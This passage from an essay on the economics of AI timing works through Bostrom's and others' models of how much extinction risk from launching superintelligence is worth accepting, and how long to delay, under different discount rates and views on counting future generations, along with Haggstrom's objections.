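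In Growiec and Prettner's main case, patience lowers the immediate risk worth accepting, although they write as if it generally raised it. With an η of 1.5, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% at a δ of 3% to 0.08% at a δ of 0.2%. Ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the highest possible well-being, so the advantage of fast growth is temporary, and a patient planner gives it little weight compared with the rest of the future.

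### A threshold of 97%

Jones's planner includes people born later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, they might face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

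(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The result is sensitive to how much longer people would live. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so people now alive are also at risk without superintelligence.

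Discounting lowers the threshold a great deal, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. With a constant yearly chance of death m and a discount rate δ, the discounted length of a life is 1/(m + δ). The figures here are calculated from Bostrom's parameters and do not appear in his tables. If δ is 3%, a life at the present death rate of 2.5% a year is worth 1/0.055, or about 18 years. A life at the lower death rate of 0.07% is worth 1/0.0307, or about 33 years. The threshold falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. If each year after a successful launch is also twice as good, the threshold is about 72%.

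People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Hardly anyone would toss a coin between dying now and living twice as long. Bostrom models this with a curve from research on health choices. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times as much. This lowers the undiscounted threshold only from 97% to about 93%.

### How long to wait

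Society need not choose between launching at once and never launching. In Bostrom's main model, the risk of extinction at launch falls by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances. If life after the launch is longer but no better, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate of 2.5%, m₁ is the later death rate of 0.07%, and r is how fast the launch risk falls. The discount rate appears only in the denominator, so raising it always lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait.

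In Bostrom's tables, it is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and the best delay is otherwise mostly under ten years. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress in safety is slow. Faster progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50%.

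When Bostrom adds a discount rate (δ) of 3%, the delays get longer. When he also makes life after the launch twice as good, they get shorter again. The next table applies his formulas to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Pure discount rate (δ) | Best delay if later life is no better | Best delay if later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
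| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

To see why discounting has opposite effects, suppose δ is 3% and the risk has already fallen to 25%. If people wait another year, some die first and everyone else starts their new life later. If that life is no better than the present one, these losses come to about 1.34 discounted years per person. But people also live through the year of waiting, which is worth 1, so the net loss is only 0.34. The further fall in risk is worth about 0.86, which is more than the loss, so they should wait.

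If later life is twice as good, the losses from waiting double to 2.69 and the benefit of lower risk doubles to 1.71. The year spent waiting is still worth only 1, so the net loss from waiting is about 1.69. That is almost the same as the benefit, so it is time to launch. Without discounting, one year of waiting is tiny compared with a life of 1,400 years, so the quality of later life hardly affects the launch date.

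Raising δ brings the best date forward if life after the launch is better than present life by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

If waiting reduces the risk of the launch by 10% a year, later life has to be at least 23% better for discounting to favour launching sooner. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, later life has to be about 3.4 times as good. If waiting never reduces the risk, discounting always lowers the risk worth taking, however good later life would be.

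Bostrom also considers safety progress that varies over time. Researchers may learn fastest once they have a system to study, and then run out of easy improvements. In that case it can be best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the assumed burst of progress. If researchers can't make the finished system safe, or competitors won't let them pause, developing it quickly leaves them less time to make it safer.

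Medical progress without superintelligence would mean fewer deaths during a delay. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 0.07% before the launch. The recommended pauses become somewhat longer with a δ of 3% and can become much longer with 1.5%, especially if the initial risk is very high. This is because, with so few deaths, impatience is almost the only reason to hurry.

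The best date also differs from person to person. With no discounting, and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date, since sick and elderly people have the least time to wait.

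### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom is alarmed that Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future, now leaves them out of his analysis. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving the interests of possible future people to later work, and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Haggstrom finds this evasive, because readers may remember the advice to hurry and forget its conditions. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

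This objection counts against the comparison with surgery, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong, because a calculation can be correct even if it covers only some of what matters. A surgical patient chooses for herself and risks her own life. People who launch superintelligence also risk the lives of those who refused and the existence of everyone who would have come later. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but Haggstrom thinks anyone launching superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

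Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. This covers only concern for people who are already alive, so it doesn't offset many people's wish for humanity to continue after them.

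Another limitation is that Bostrom treats death as the worst that could happen. If a failed launch could leave people alive in great misery, comparing life expectancies would understate the danger.

### Discounting later years and leaving out later people

Bostrom gets his short delays even when δ is zero, so they do not depend on impatience. He leaves out people who do not yet exist, which is a different choice from discounting. With this restriction and a δ of zero, the happiness of someone now alive counts in full even in the year 3000, while a child born next year counts for nothing. With no restriction and a δ of 3%, the child's first year counts for about 97% as much as a year of life today, and anyone's happiness in the year 3000 counts for almost nothing.

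In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk of extinction in his model can also represent the expected share of people who die. A 50% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of half the population, since the expected loss of life for people now alive is the same. But in the second case half the population survives and can have descendants, so a planner who counts those descendants has a strong reason to prefer it, whatever δ is.

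An adapted version of Bostrom's formula shows how each choice affects the best launch date. Suppose again that the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that a successful launch doubles well-being in every later year. For the planner who counts everyone, suppose also that births replace deaths, and that other causes have a 0.01% chance of ending humanity each year, both before and after the launch.

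| Pure discount rate (δ) | Whose well-being counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People alive now | 9 years | 19% |
| 3% | People alive now | 7 years | 25% |
| 0 | Everyone, including later generations | 66 years | 0.05% |
| 3% | Everyone, including later generations | 14 years | 11% |

At a δ of zero, counting later generations adds 57 years to the wait and reduces the acceptable risk from 19% to one in 2,000. People who die during the wait lose their chance of a much longer life, and this loss outweighs the other considerations when only people alive today count. Counting later generations makes waiting less harmful, because other people replace those who die and enjoy the gains later. It also makes extinction worse, because extinction would destroy thousands of years of well-being. At a δ of 3%, counting later generations adds only about seven years to the wait.

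The figure of 66 years depends on superintelligence doing nothing to reduce other dangers. If the risk from those dangers were 0.1% a year before the launch and 0.01% a year after it, the best delay would be about 38 years.

Counting only people who exist also makes the right date depend on when someone calculates it. More than a billion people will be born during a nine-year wait. They will then count, and since most of them can expect to live for many decades, their interests favour waiting longer. Bostrom notes the similar danger that each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons for delay. A planner who counted everyone from the start, at a constant δ, would have no such reason to change the date.
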